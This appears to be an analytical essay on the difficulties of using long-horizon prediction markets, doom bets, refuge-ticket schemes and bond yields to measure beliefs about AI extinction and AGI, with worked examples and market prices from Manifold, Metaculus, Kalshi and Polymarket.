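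Other evidence is more favourable to markets. *Prediction Market Accuracy in the Long Run* (Berg, Nelson and Rietz, 2008) compared the Iowa Electronic Markets with national polls for the American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, and found that the markets beat the polls at longer horizons too. But it used contracts on vote shares, which in a two-party race are usually near 50%, where discounting keeps out about as many buyers as sellers. Beating the polls also doesn't show that events priced at 5% happen about 5% of the time.

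Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, simulated markets with language models as the traders and compared a four-day wait with a two-year wait. The longer wait made prices less accurate, but the bias was 0.72 percentage points, much smaller than theory and earlier data had suggested. Language models have no living expenses and give up no interest on savings, so a long wait may affect their trading less than it would affect a person's. This work is hard to extrapolate to 2050, because the longest market in Page and Clemen's data ran for 649 days and Maresca's simulated wait was two years.

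### Interest, loans and resale

The obvious remedy is to let the stakes grow. In *Long-Term Prediction Markets*, Antweiler proposes that the market's operator invest traders' cash in a diversified portfolio. If the stakes earn rate i and the winner receives the growth, the discount factor becomes ((1 + i)/(1 + r))^T. When i equals r, the factor is 1 and the gap disappears.

Partial interest helps less than one might expect over a long period. Long Bets, the Long Now Foundation's service for wagers like Kapor and Kurzweil's, invests the stakes, but the foundation takes half the growth, according to *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*. A trader who could earn 4% elsewhere would in effect receive 2%.

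A platform can instead lend traders part of their stake until the question resolves. *Problems with Manifold's Loan System* argues that these loans reduce the cost of waiting but don't remove it, because the loan is always smaller than the initial cost of the bet. The next table applies each remedy to the trader who puts the probability at 10% and faces a 24-year wait.

| Arrangement | Prices at which she does nothing |
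|---|---|
| No interest, held to the end | 3.9% to 64.9% |
| Stakes earn 2% a year | 6.3% to 43.5% |
| Interest-free loan of 80% of the stake until resolution | 7.6% to 31.4% |
| Resale after two years, at 10 cents on average | 9.2% to 16.8% |
| Stakes earn 4% a year | None (she is indifferent at 10%) |

Resale seems to help a lot, because she needs to wait only two years. When a user asked why anyone would bet YES on one of Manifold's five-worlds markets, which resolves in 2150, the answer was that a bettor might expect the perceived probability to rise. But a trader who plans to resell is forecasting a price, much as traders do in a self-resolving market. Her assumption of 10 cents also depends on finding a buyer in 2028 who will accept a 22-year wait. If the contract paid no interest, that buyer could not find a counterparty who also planned to hold to the end, so the price would depend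 on hopes of another resale.

### A contract that pays when everyone is dead

Paying traders full interest on their stakes would fix the waiting problem for a contract on, say, AI's share of the economy in 2050, but not for one on extinction. Suppose a contract pays $1 in 24 years if AI has killed everyone. A trader who buys YES can't collect if she is right, because she will be dead, while NO pays in every outcome where she is alive.

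If she cares only about money at the end of the 24 years, YES is worthless to her at any price. She compares NO with the bank, and she can enjoy either only if she survives, which has probability 1 − p. Her expected gain from choosing NO is

(1 − p) × [1 − (1 − q)(1 + r)^T].

Her belief about extinction appears only outside the square brackets, so it changes the size of her gain but not whether she gains. She buys NO when q is above 1 − d, or 61%, whether she puts the risk of extinction at 1% or 90%. If the exchange pays full interest, she buys NO whenever q is above zero. A market of such traders would then push q to zero, however likely they thought extinction was.

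A positive price must come from some other motive. A trader might buy YES for fun, to draw attention to the risk, or in the hope of reselling after an alarming accident and spending the money while there is time. The hope of resale connects the price somewhat to danger, but only to danger that other traders notice before it is too late.

The price becomes little more informative if the trader also values spending before 2050. If she spends part of her income and saves the rest for 2050, she still has to choose between NO and her other savings. Extinction would make both worthless, so p cancels out again.

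Her belief does matter if she would rather spend every dollar now than save it. Suppose she values a dollar in 2050, if she is alive to have it, at 30 cents today. She gives up spending to buy NO only when YES trades above 73% if she thinks extinction has a 10% chance, and only above 85% if she thinks it has a 50% chance. But a more impatient trader who values the 2050 dollar at 17 cents, and puts the risk at only 10%, would also wait for a price of 85%, so an observer couldn't tell from that price whether a trader thought extinction more likely or was just more impatient.

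The pessimist would benefit from the opposite deal, in which she receives money now and pays it back later if everyone is still alive. An ordinary exchange can't offer this, because it holds both sides' stakes until the contract resolves.

### Bets paid in advance

Econlib (2012), an economics website, called this kind of deal an "uninsurance policy", since the seller collects the premium upfront and pays out only if things turn out fine. The best-known example is a bet between the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. In January 2017, Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 (Caplan 2017). Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth".

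Yudkowsky breaks even when the $100 equals the present value of his expected repayment, 200(1 − p)/(1 + r)^13, where r is the interest rate after inflation. Solving for p gives p = 1 − (1 + r)^13/2. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes a second wager with the same final date. Caplan paid $250 to Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, and is due $500 back, also adjusted for inflation.

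| Real interest rate | Break-even chance of doom, 2017 bet | Break-even chance of doom, 2026 bet |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35% | About 46% |
| 4% | 17% | About 42% |

The interest rate matters much less in the second bet because the wait is under four years. Shorter bets therefore measure belief better, though they cover less time.

These figures apply to someone who values the money today. If Caplan treats the $100 as savings for 2030, he faces the same choice as the buyer of NO, and the chance of doom doesn't affect it. He described the 2017 wager this way himself, as primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, the rate at which money doubles in 13 years.

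Yudkowsky's side of the bet isn't a clear statement of belief either, since he said in the comments that it did not necessarily reflect a strong view about the date. He explained that he had lost two bets worth thousands of dollars in 2016 while Caplan kept winning his, so he had jokingly tried to use Caplan's luck to save the world.

Another economist, Scott Sumner, asked in the same comments how the bet differed from any other loan. A pessimist who can borrow from a bank at a real rate below 5.5% can get the same money now and owe less later than she would under the bet. If she can't, accepting the bet may show only that she wants cheap credit. Accepting the bet is evidence of strong pessimism only when its terms are worse than a loan's, and in that case she has no financial reason to accept it.

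Colbourn's earlier, larger bet is an example. In 2024 Vasco Grilo, who doubted that extinction was near, gave €10,000 to the campaign group PauseAI. Under the terms in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us*, Colbourn or his heirs must pay €20,000, adjusted for inflation, if any of them is alive at the end of 2027. Commenters told Colbourn that he should have borrowed instead. He answered that banks had refused him a mortgage because his income was irregular, and that he could only get cryptocurrency-backed loans, which cost about 10% a year. Even at that rate, repaying a €10,000 loan would have cost him about €14,200.

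He had two other reasons for making the bet. He thought that money for PauseAI in 2024 would do more good than twice as much at the end of 2027, and he wanted to show publicly how serious he was. The bet's odds therefore don't measure his estimate of the probability of extinction, because he could rationally have accepted the same terms with a lower estimate if he valued the publicity enough.

The risk of default makes it even harder to infer a probability of extinction from the odds. Grilo could have earned about 5% a year in shares, so he calculated that the bet was worth making if he expected to receive at least 60% of the repayment. Extinction and refusal to pay reduce the expected repayment in the same way. In the 2017 bet, discounting at 2% a year, Caplan would break even at a 35% chance of doom if he were sure of repayment. If he thought Yudkowsky had a 20% chance of defaulting if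 the world survived, he would break even at 19%.

Collateral could prevent default, but a pessimist who locks up $200 to receive $100 has less to spend before the extinction she expects. A house is better security, since she can go on living in it. Colbourn considered using a house, but had heard that a court probably wouldn't enforce the contract. Escrow would have tied up the money, and automated contracts on a blockchain would have required far more collateral than the debt. He ended up relying on his reputation.

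The need for trust also limits who can bet. Econlib suggested that someone who receives $1 should promise to repay about $2 after twelve years with collateral and maybe $4 without it. At 4% interest, an honest borrower breaks even on the first promise if she sees a 20% chance of disaster, and on the second if she sees a 60% chance. Poorer pessimists, who have less collateral, therefore need much stronger beliefs than richer ones. Lenders also have reason to avoid anyone who plans to spend everything before the end, as a firm believer in doom might. Someone old and without heirs may like the terms whatever he believes about AI, because he expects to die before the debt is due.

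Caplan says he has never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the final years, and he thinks they would if they took their view seriously. This is a fair challenge to someone who is nearly certain of doom by 2030, but it doesn't apply to most worried people. Someone who shares the tournament experts' median forecast of a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 should refuse Yudkowsky's side of the bet at either interest rate in the table.

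### Tickets to a refuge

The economist Robin Hanson proposed trading something that stays valuable until just before a disaster. In *Refuge Markets* he imagines a shelter, perhaps in a mine, with years of food and power. Forty expert hunter-gatherers or farmers, ten technicians and thirty amateurs would live there, and the shelter would take in supplies and new residents every six months. People could trade tickets for the amateurs' places years ahead, with each ticket covering a stated period. If traders became more afraid of a disaster in 2040, the price of tickets for 2040 should rise.

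Ticket prices would also move with interest rates and general wealth. Hanson's later version, *Compare Refuge, Resort*, therefore pairs each refuge with a resort that is about as comfortable but offers little protection. The number of resort tickets that traders will give for one refuge ticket indicates the danger. Both kinds of ticket are paid for in advance, so the cost of waiting roughly cancels out.

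The ratio still isn't a probability, because it also depends on how well the refuge works and how much the holder values her life. Suppose a stay at the resort is worth $1,000, the chance of disaster during the stay is 0.1%, the refuge would raise her chance of survival in a disaster by 50 percentage points, and she values her life at $5 million. The protection is worth $2,500 to her on top of the $1,000 stay, so she would give 3.5 resort tickets for a refuge ticket. She would give only 1.5 if the refuge raised her chance of survival by 10 points, or if it worked as well as before but the chance of disaster were 0.02%.

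This limitation is serious for AI because a refuge might save people from an engineered virus, but probably not from a hostile system that controls the surface and can wait or dig. Traders who expected a disaster of that second kind would pay nothing extra for the refuge, so the ratio would stay at one even if they thought extinction likely. Hanson suggests building several levels of refuge so that prices would show how severe a disaster traders expect. That would help for disasters that the strongest refuge can withstand.

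The best use Hanson proposes for the tickets is to compare policies. One set could be valid only if governments start a certain programme, and another only if they don't. If the ratio is higher in the first set, traders think the programme adds to the danger. Errors that affect both sets equally, such as a wrong value for life, matter less in this comparison. It could still mislead if the programme also affected how well the refuge worked.

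Ticket holders might fail to reach the refuge in time, or the staff might not let them in. Hanson would sell lower-priority tickets to fill empty places, and he argues that broken promises distort the policy advice only if they are more likely under one policy than under another. A commenter thought that those in power would confiscate the tickets. Buyers would also have to be rich enough to pay and close enough to get there, and Hanson accepts that somebody would have to subsidise the scheme.

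Futarchy is Hanson's idea of choosing policies by market prices. *Futarchy xrisks and near misses* argues that collecting on bets about existential risks is a smaller problem than how irrationally people think about those risks, because the market does little to correct their thinking. Traders who dismiss the risk can make money in every year without a disaster.

### Warning events and survival

Traders can collect on events that kill few or none of them. A contract might pay if an AI system causes $100 billion in damage by 2035, or if a developer loses control of one for a week. The price would reflect how likely traders think that event is, subject to the usual distortions from waiting. To estimate the chance of extinction from that price, a reader would also need to know how likely extinction is if the event happens and if it doesn't, and neither probability can be read from the contract.

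A higher chance of a warning can mean a higher or lower risk of extinction. Suppose the chance of a warning rises from 30% to 60%. If extinction has a 5% chance after a warning and 1% otherwise, the overall risk rises from 2.2% to 3.4%. But if a warning leads governments to act, so that the risk is 1% after one and 3% otherwise, the overall risk falls from 2.4% to 1.8%. Forecasters disagree about which case is more realistic.

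Bets on economic change have a similar limitation. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a bet that runs until the end of 2044. Karnofsky expects AI to transform the economy but is undecided about whether the change will be good or bad. He wins $5,000 if there is a dramatic enough change, such as a fourfold rise in world output. The outcome will be observable if people are around, but Karnofsky's side of the bet covers both prosperity and disaster.

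The chance of extinction also distorts the prices of contracts on events that some people survive. Suppose a contract pays $1 if AI kills more than 10% of humanity, the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe. A trader gives a 10% chance to extinction, 4% to a catastrophe that she would survive and 86% to neither. She thinks the event has a 14% chance, since extinction also meets the threshold. But she can spend money only if she survives, and in that case the chance that YES pays is 4/90. She would therefore pay only 4.4 cents for YES, even with full interest on her stake.

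The distortion can go the other way. Suppose she puts the chance of an international moratorium on advanced AI at 20%, and her chance of survival at 90% with one and 50% without. She then has an 18% chance of living to collect on YES and a 40% chance of living to collect on NO, so YES is worth 18/58 of a dollar, or about 31 cents, to her. Reading that price as her probability of a moratorium would overstate it by about half.

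In both cases she prices the event given that she survives. A contract can make this explicit by cancelling all trades if humanity dies out. Metaculus' series on life five years after AGI in effect does this for its forecasts. The condition clarifies what the price means, but it doesn't change what a trader will pay, because a trader who dies can use neither a refund nor a payout. The price still doesn't measure the chance of survival. Pessimists who prefer to spend their money now may also stay out, so the price would be set by people who are more optimistic about what surviving would be like.

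Such a price can be a dangerous guide to policy. If faster development raised the chance of widespread prosperity, given survival, from 40% to 60%, and the chance of extinction from 5% to 20%, a contract on prosperity conditional on survival would rise from 40 cents to 60. The price would not reflect the greater risk of extinction.

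## What prices on AI futures have shown

Prices on AI outcomes as far away as 2150 come from Manifold, where people bet a play currency called mana (Ṁ). The main real-money contracts on AGI end by 2030. Investors hold trillions of dollars in bonds that run for decades, but those bonds pay the same amount whatever happens with AI.

### The five worlds

The five worlds that Aaronson and Barak described range from disappointing AI (AI-Fizzle) to extinction (Paperclipalypse). The table shows how Metaculus forecasters and the traders in two Manifold markets rated them. The second column gives the total number of people who had taken part by then.

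| Source and date | People | AI-Fizzle | Futurama | AI-Dystopia | Singularia | Paperclipalypse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2025 | 230 | 11.8% | 27.1% | 24.7% | 20% | 16.5% |
| Metaculus, after July 2025 | 245 | | 30.6% | 24.4% | 19% | |
| Metaculus, after July 2025 (another copy) | 245 | | 29.9% | 26.3% | 18.3% | |
| Manifold, creator's market, September 2024 | 44 | 5% | 18% | 31% | 23% | 22% |
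| Manifold, creator's market, January 2025 | 51 | 20% | 22% | 9% | 33% | 16% |
| Manifold, creator's market, before May 2025 | 55 | 0.7% | 38% | 18% | 34% | 9% |
| Manifold, creator's market, May 2025 | 69 | 6% | 36% | 9% | 19% | 30% |
| Manifold, moderators' market, April 2025 | 73 | 10% | 30% | 10% | 43% | 7% |
| Manifold, moderators' market, December 2025 | 77 | 10% | 36% | 9% | 38% | 7% |

The row with 55 traders comes from a copy of the page stored in August 2025. The copy from May already shows 69 traders, and that count can't go down, so the August copy must show an older version of the page. Paperclipalypse therefore rose from 9% to 30%, though it appears to drop to 9% by August if the copies are ordered by storage date.

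On Metaculus, the forecasts barely changed after July 2025. The two later copies list only the three leading worlds, and every figure is within four percentage points of July's. That leaves about 26% for AI-Fizzle and Paperclipalypse combined, down from 28% in July.

The later copies also differ from each other by up to two points, although both show 245 forecasters. Changes that small can come from a few existing forecasters revising their numbers.

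Prices in the creator's market moved further, on very little trading. Between the copies with 51 and 55 traders, people bet another Ṁ351, while AI-Fizzle fell from 20% to 0.7% and Futurama rose from 22% to 38%. Manifold gives new users Ṁ1,000, so one newcomer could have made all of those bets with about a third of that money. Paperclipalypse rose from 9% to 30% over the next Ṁ2,178 of trading. One trader, whose comment appeared beside a bet of Ṁ4, complained that 1.2% was much too low for AI-Fizzle because anyone's view of technology could be wrong by a couple of decades.

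By June 2026 the market had 117 traders and about Ṁ22,000 of trading, according to *tailcalled*, a page about the market's creator on Accrue, a site that tracks prediction markets. That means nearly three quarters of the trading came after the 30% price, so that price may be well out of date.

### Two prices for one question

The moderators' market has almost the same options and the same end date, so news about AI should affect both markets alike. Yet in the spring of 2025, Paperclipalypse stood at 7% in one and 30% in the other, and Singularia at 43% and 19%. These gaps are as large as any change in either market over time, so a jump in only one market is weak evidence that anything happened in the world.

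The moderators' market looks steadier, but it is also thinly traded. One commenter's Ṁ2,000 bet made up about a fifth of everything traded by December 2025. Futurama gained six points from April to December, even though people bet only Ṁ137 more in that time.

In an ordinary market, traders would quickly close a gap like the one on Paperclipalypse. They could buy NO in the creator's market for 70 and YES in the moderators' market for 7. If the two markets resolve the same way, one of these bets will pay 100, a gain of 30% on the 77 spent. But the payment comes in 2150, so the return is about 0.2% a year. That return also depends on the creator and the moderators agreeing about which outcome occurred. A trader who noticed the duplicate pointed it out for anyone who "cares about arbitrage in 120 years". The creator of the moderators' market wrote that 2050 and 2150 are both "too late for profit-seeking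 bets".

Harrison Nathan, another Manifold user, tried to measure how much traders on the site discount a payout for the time they must wait for it. His market, "What is Manifold's Yield Curve?", is named after the curve that shows the interest rate on loans of each length. If traders would pay 40 today for a claim that is certain to pay 100 in 24 years, the implied rate is 3.9% a year. With such rates, a reader could judge how much the wait lowers the price of a long-range claim. The market had attracted 24 traders by June 2026, according to Accrue's *Harrison Nathan*.

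*Problems and Solutions to Long term Prediction Markets* (2024), by an adviser to a smaller play-money site, explains why this approach is difficult. Nobody wants to bet against a claim that is certain to pay, so a trader who tries to push its price up to a sensible level has to keep spending or accept paper losses for years. The article also points out that the two sides of a long shot must stake unequal amounts. At a price of 2%, a NO buyer must put up 49 times as much as a YES buyer.

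### Extinction by a given date

Manifold users have also created many markets on whether AI will wipe out humanity by a given year. *Probability of AI caused disaster*, a LessWrong post apparently from early 2025, collects the markets' prices. Accrue's pages *Metastable* and *James Dillard* give an earlier and a later price.

| Market | Price | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI extinction before 2030, Eliezer Yudkowsky's market | 21% | September 2023 |
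| The same market | 13% | Early 2025 |
| AI extinction before 2030, Martin Randall's market | 5% | Early 2025 |
| AI extinction before 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150 | 12% to 13% each | Early 2025 |
| Extinction if superintelligence arrives by 2030 | 32% | Early 2025 |
| AI extinction before 2100, James Dillard's market | 14% | June 2026 |

The prices for 2060 to 2150 barely change with the date. If the risk were 12% by 2060 and the yearly risk stayed the same after that, the total would reach about 37% by 2150. *Probability of AI caused disaster* takes the flat prices to mean that traders see little danger after 2060. That is possible, since many people think the dangerous period is when AI first surpasses humans. But traders may also have a general estimate of the chance of doom, around one in eight, and enter it whatever year the question gives. They can't profit from a market on 2150, so they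 have little reason to think hard about how the risk differs between dates.

Nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct. Yudkowsky tried to solve this by setting his market to resolve as "N/A" in 2027, three years before the date in its question, and return everyone's mana. Until then, a trader who buys YES can sell at a profit if the price rises, so traders are betting on how the price will move before 2027. But if everyone literally gets their mana back, that would also undo the profits from earlier sales, leaving little at stake except a temporarily larger balance.

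His design may explain part of the gap between 13% and 5%. In Randall's market, anyone who buys NO at 95 gets 100 in 2030 if humanity survives, which pulls the price down. Yudkowsky's market offers no such payment. *Probability of AI caused disaster* also suggests that people who share Yudkowsky's fears are more likely to find his market. It adds that these people might know more about the risk, so the lower price isn't necessarily more accurate. Another user, Metastable, created a market that resolves while traders can still collect. It covers whether Yudkowsky's price would be higher in the third quarter of 2026 than the 21% of September 2023, and traders put the chance at 12%.

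Dillard's market is by far the largest of these, with 814 traders and about Ṁ4.2 million of trading, so one newcomer can't have set its price of 14%. But that price conflicts with the 1% that Metaculus forecasters gave for human extinction by 2100 from any cause, on a question by jzima (2017), because extinction by AI can't be more likely than extinction from any cause. The two forecasts differ by a factor of 14, while the superforecasters' and AI experts' medians for AI extinction in the 2022 tournament differed by a factor of eight.

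Both numbers have known faults. On Manifold, someone who thinks 14% is far too high can buy NO at 86, but would earn only 0.2% a year until 2100. Metaculus forecasters don't have to lock up money, but they can enjoy a good score only if humanity survives, which favours low forecasts. A commenter on Kendiukhov's *AI doom markets* calls Manifold's extinction markets "mana-weighted polls". The 14% does seem best read as the average view of several hundred people who like betting on Manifold, weighted towards the keenest bettors.

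Forecasts on the same site can also conflict. In the comments on Manifold's *Will humanity go extinct before 2030?*, the user jack multiplied five Metaculus forecasts for the steps from the arrival of weak AGI, through superintelligence and a bad transition, to the death of the last survivors. He got a 3.6% chance of extinction this decade, while Metaculus forecasters at the time gave 1.4% for the whole century. He thought the true figure would be higher than his product because the steps are correlated. He also wasn't surprised that his market, which covers every cause, traded below Randall's, which covers only AI. AI researchers' answers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey conflicted in the same way.

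Prices in small markets can be weak evidence, because a little trading can move them a lot. In April 2026, Manifold's *If AI wipes out humanity, which organization(s) will be primarily responsible* had eight traders, and OpenAI was at 24%. By May, a ninth trader had joined, total volume had grown by Ṁ50, and OpenAI was at 48%.

Manifold's market *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* stood at 5% with seven traders. Yudkowsky commented that in most cases where AI kills that many people, it kills everyone. He wrote that this leaves the narrower case in which AI kills half a billion people and Manifold still operates well enough to settle bets. A trader who cares about collecting would price only that narrower case, so Yudkowsky could consider 5% too high while expecting AI to kill everyone.

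### Explaining survival

Some markets openly assume that people survive. Manifold's *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason?* starts from the premise that continued AI development leads to catastrophe by default. If humanity is extinct, the market resolves as "N/A". In July 2025, with 27 traders and Ṁ2,595 of trading, the prices were:

| Reason for survival | Price |
|---|---|
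| AI winter | 42% |
| Benign superintelligence | 30% |
| Effective international moratorium | 15% |
| Other | 13% |

Traders considered "AI winter" the most likely way for humanity to survive, but that option no longer requires AI progress to stall. The original rules defined an AI winter as a time when progress has slowed or reversed and superintelligence is no longer a live threat. In early July 2025, the creator clarified that if humanity is alive and no significant political restraint exists, the answer is "AI winter" even if superintelligence is still a live prospect. The option now also covers a 2035 in which AI has kept improving quickly but nobody has finished building a superintelligence.

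A day later the creator also clarified that "Benign superintelligence" applies whenever a superintelligence exists and the human species survives, even if the system is malign or has killed many people. A takeover that left a few million people alive would resolve as benign. Under these rules, the 42% and 30% are closer to prices on whether superintelligence will exist by 2035, conditional on human survival, and are little evidence of why people would survive.

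Another market, Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100*, is about how dangerous people should have thought AI was in 2023. It stood at 38% with 17 traders. In 2100 its creator plans to resolve it by polling philosophers, superforecasters, AI professionals and any superintelligences about the chance that AI would cause extinction or something worse before 2075. Respondents will know that humanity survived, so they may underestimate how large the risk was. Traders who expect this should bid below their own estimate of the risk. But only Ṁ388 had been bet, so the price is hardly evidence that traders think the risk is higher than 38%.

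### Real money on an announcement

The main real-money contracts on AGI depend on what OpenAI announces. Kalshi's contract is also listed in the cryptocurrency wallet Solflare, whose page *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* gives the rule for the latest deadline. The contract resolves Yes if OpenAI announces by 31 December 2029 that it has attained AGI, with OpenAI itself as the source. In April 2026 the prices were 15% for an announcement before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030.

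These three prices suggest that traders saw about the same chance of an announcement each year, provided none had come before. If none comes in 2026, the chance of one in 2027 is (26 − 15)/(100 − 15), or 13%. If none has come by the end of 2027, the chance over the next two years is 24%, which is again about 13% a year. Continuing at that rate would give about 96% by 2050, but nobody has bet on that figure.

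Polymarket's version is slightly broader. According to Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027*, it resolves Yes if OpenAI "or an official representative of the company" announces by 31 December 2026 that it has created an AGI. Official information is the main source, but a consensus of credible reporting also counts. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* notes that the rules name several sources but don't specify which one prevails if they conflict. Disputes go through UMA's Optimistic Oracle, as with the market on Zelensky's suit.

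The price was 12% in early June 2026. The Information had earlier reported 11% to 15% on Kalshi and Polymarket for an announcement "next year", which presumably meant 2026. If traders had started the year at 13% and learned nothing, the price should have fallen to about 8% by June, because fewer months remained. It may have stayed at 12% because traders had come to think an announcement more likely, or because few people cared enough to sell. The contract had 504 traders, $78,000 in total volume and about $9,000 available to trade against. The suit market had attracted more than 2,500 times as much.

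An earlier contract, on whether OpenAI would announce in 2025 that it had achieved AGI, had more trading volume, at $358,000. In the last trades, YES sold for 0.1 cents, according to Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2025*.

None of these rules defines AGI. OpenAI could announce it early to impress investors, or avoid the word for years because it would alarm regulators. A price of 44% is therefore a forecast of what OpenAI will say, although better technology presumably makes an announcement more likely.

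### What loose wording does to a price

Traders use the word "rulescuck" for someone who correctly predicts an event but loses the bet on a technicality. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* illustrates it with a 2026 market on whether Iran's leader, Ali Khamenei, would be out of power. Under the market's rules, he would be out of power if he resigned, was detained or otherwise lost his position.

A trader might have given him a 10% chance of formally leaving and a 20% chance of keeping his title while others made the decisions. If she thought the resolver had an even chance of counting the second case, YES was worth 20 cents to her. An outsider would be wrong to read that price as her probability that he would formally leave, which was 10%, or that he would lose real power, which was 30%.

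The OpenAI contracts have the same weakness. Suppose an executive tells an interviewer that the company has "basically" built AGI. The price on Polymarket might jump from 12% to 50% and stay there until the token holders vote, even though no system had improved. Kalshi could resolve its contract differently after the same remark because it uses a different rule.

Wording also affects markets on damage. In early 2025, one Manifold market put the chance at 44% that an AI-related disaster would kill a million people or cause $1 trillion of damage before 2070. A reader of *Probability of AI caused disaster* asked whether the roughly $1 trillion that technology shares had lost when the Chinese company DeepSeek's model went viral would count. The post's author replied that the market's creator probably meant something more direct, but the rules did not exclude it.

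### Why the contracts stop so early

American law restricts what an event contract can cover more than how long it can run. The Commodity Exchange Act lets the Commodity Futures Trading Commission block contracts that involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or unlawful acts if it finds them contrary to the public interest. A contract on an AI catastrophe could fall under that rule if it covered attacks or wars, but a contract on a company's announcement would not. Exchanges must also avoid listing contracts that are easy to manipulate. Contracts that a single company can settle with a press release are hard to reconcile with that requirement, but they trade anyway.

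Weak demand is probably the bigger obstacle. *Problems and Solutions to Long term Prediction Markets* found in 2024 that a Kalshi market resolving in 2030 had only a few thousand dollars in trades and open orders, too little for a serious trader. *Mantic Monday* argues that sports betting is so profitable that companies have little reason to work on questions that are distant, conditional or hard to resolve. An exchange that charges a fee on each trade earns more from weekly football matches than from a contract that people buy once and hold for 24 years.

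Interest on stakes has not solved this. Interactive Brokers, an American brokerage, pays holders of its event contracts the US central bank's short-term interest rate minus half a percentage point on the position's current value. *Problems and Solutions to Long term Prediction Markets* estimates that a trader would still need an edge of about 20% over ten years to match traditional investments. Half a point a year compounds to only about 5% over that period, so the estimate must assume that her other investments earn nearly two points a year more than the contract. That is reasonable if she would otherwise buy shares, but the shortfall is small if she would otherwise keep her money in a savings account. Over ten years, that smaller shortfall would keep far fewer people out of the market than paying no interest would.

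### What bond yields could reveal

Bonds trade heavily, and investors can lend for thirty years at a time. The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* that investors' beliefs about AI should show up in real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People have less reason to save if they expect AI to make them much richer or to kill them, so in either case lenders would demand a higher rate.

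A standard equation expresses this:

r = ρ + δ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is ordinary impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth rate of people's spending, and θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. The equation follows from the choice of someone deciding whether to lend a dollar for a year. With probability 1 − δ, she survives and gets back 1 + r dollars. Each of those dollars is worth about θg less to her because she will be richer, and ρ less because she is impatient. She is indifferent about lending when r makes up for all three losses.

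With ρ = 1%, θ = 1 and 2% growth, the rate is 3%. If everyone expected 30% growth, the rate would be 31%. If they expected ordinary growth and a 10% chance of extinction each year, it would be 13%. Low long-term rates are therefore evidence that investors don't expect either outcome soon.

The strength of this evidence depends on the probability in question, because few people are certain of either outcome. If money due in T years has a probability p of being worthless, the yearly rate on a T-year bond rises by −ln(1 − p)/T. Extinction would make the money worthless, and extreme abundance would nearly do so. After ten years of 30% growth, people would be about 14 times as rich, and with θ = 1 an extra dollar would be worth about a fourteenth as much to them.

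| Chance that the money is worthless | Rise in the 10-year rate | Rise in the 30-year rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.3 points | 0.1 points |
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 2.9 points | 1.0 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

A widespread belief that doom or abundance is as likely as not by 2036 would have an obvious effect on bond yields. But the AI experts' median forecast in the 2022 tournament was a 3% chance of extinction by the end of the century. Spread evenly over that period, this risk would add only about 0.04 percentage points to yields, which can move far more than that in a day. Even Manifold's 14% would add only about 0.2 points. Bond yields can therefore provide evidence against the most dramatic expectations, but they can't settle the disagreement between the tournament's two groups. They also can't distinguish expectations of doom from expectations of abundance,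 since both raise rates.

Other causes of changes in bond yields are also hard to remove. The real yield on thirty-year US government bonds rose from about zero in early 2022 to around 2.5% in 2025. More than half of that rise came before ChatGPT's release, while central banks were raising rates to fight inflation. Applied to the whole rise, the formula would still give a better than even chance of doom or abundance within thirty years.

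Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, tried to isolate the effect of AI by examining US bond yields around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields fell on average and stayed lower for weeks, whereas they should have risen if the releases had made investors expect faster growth or greater danger. In terms of the equation, the fall means that investors had come to expect slower growth in spending or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome.

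This result is surprising, and it can be questioned on several grounds. Investors knew that new models were coming, so a release moves prices only if it is better or worse than expected, and even an impressive model could disappoint them. People who fear for their jobs may save more, which lowers rates, although Andrews and Farboodi did not find that greater uncertainty about growth explained the fall. There were also few major releases, and inflation figures and central bank decisions affect yields over several weeks too. If yields typically move 0.06 points a day, the average three-week change across sixteen separate releases would have a standard error of about 0.06 points, and a larger one if the periods overlap. The study is better evidence that releases didn't make investors expect explosive growth than that they made investors expect a slowdown.

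A more basic objection is that investors may be wrong, and a pessimist who bets on higher interest rates profits only if others come to share her fears in time. Scrooge McDuck, in *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform*, also rejects the idea that sincere pessimists should borrow heavily, because a large debt would ruin anyone who got the timing wrong. He calls existing financial instruments "very contaminated" measures of AI risk and would prefer something like a yield curve for deaths from AI.

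He built a rough version on Manifold, with markets on whether an AI disaster will kill at least 1,000 people, 10,000 people and so on before 2029. Most people would survive such disasters and could collect their winnings. Deciding which disasters count is harder. When someone asked about a pandemic caused by a pathogen a laboratory had designed with AI, he said he had not decided, and that it would depend partly on how much human blunders were to blame. In early 2025 the markets on 1,000 and 10,000 deaths had fewer than 15 traders each. Their prices implied a 55% chance of at least 1,000 deaths and a 56% chance of at least 10,000, which is inconsistent because any disaster that kills 10,000 people also kills at least 1,000.
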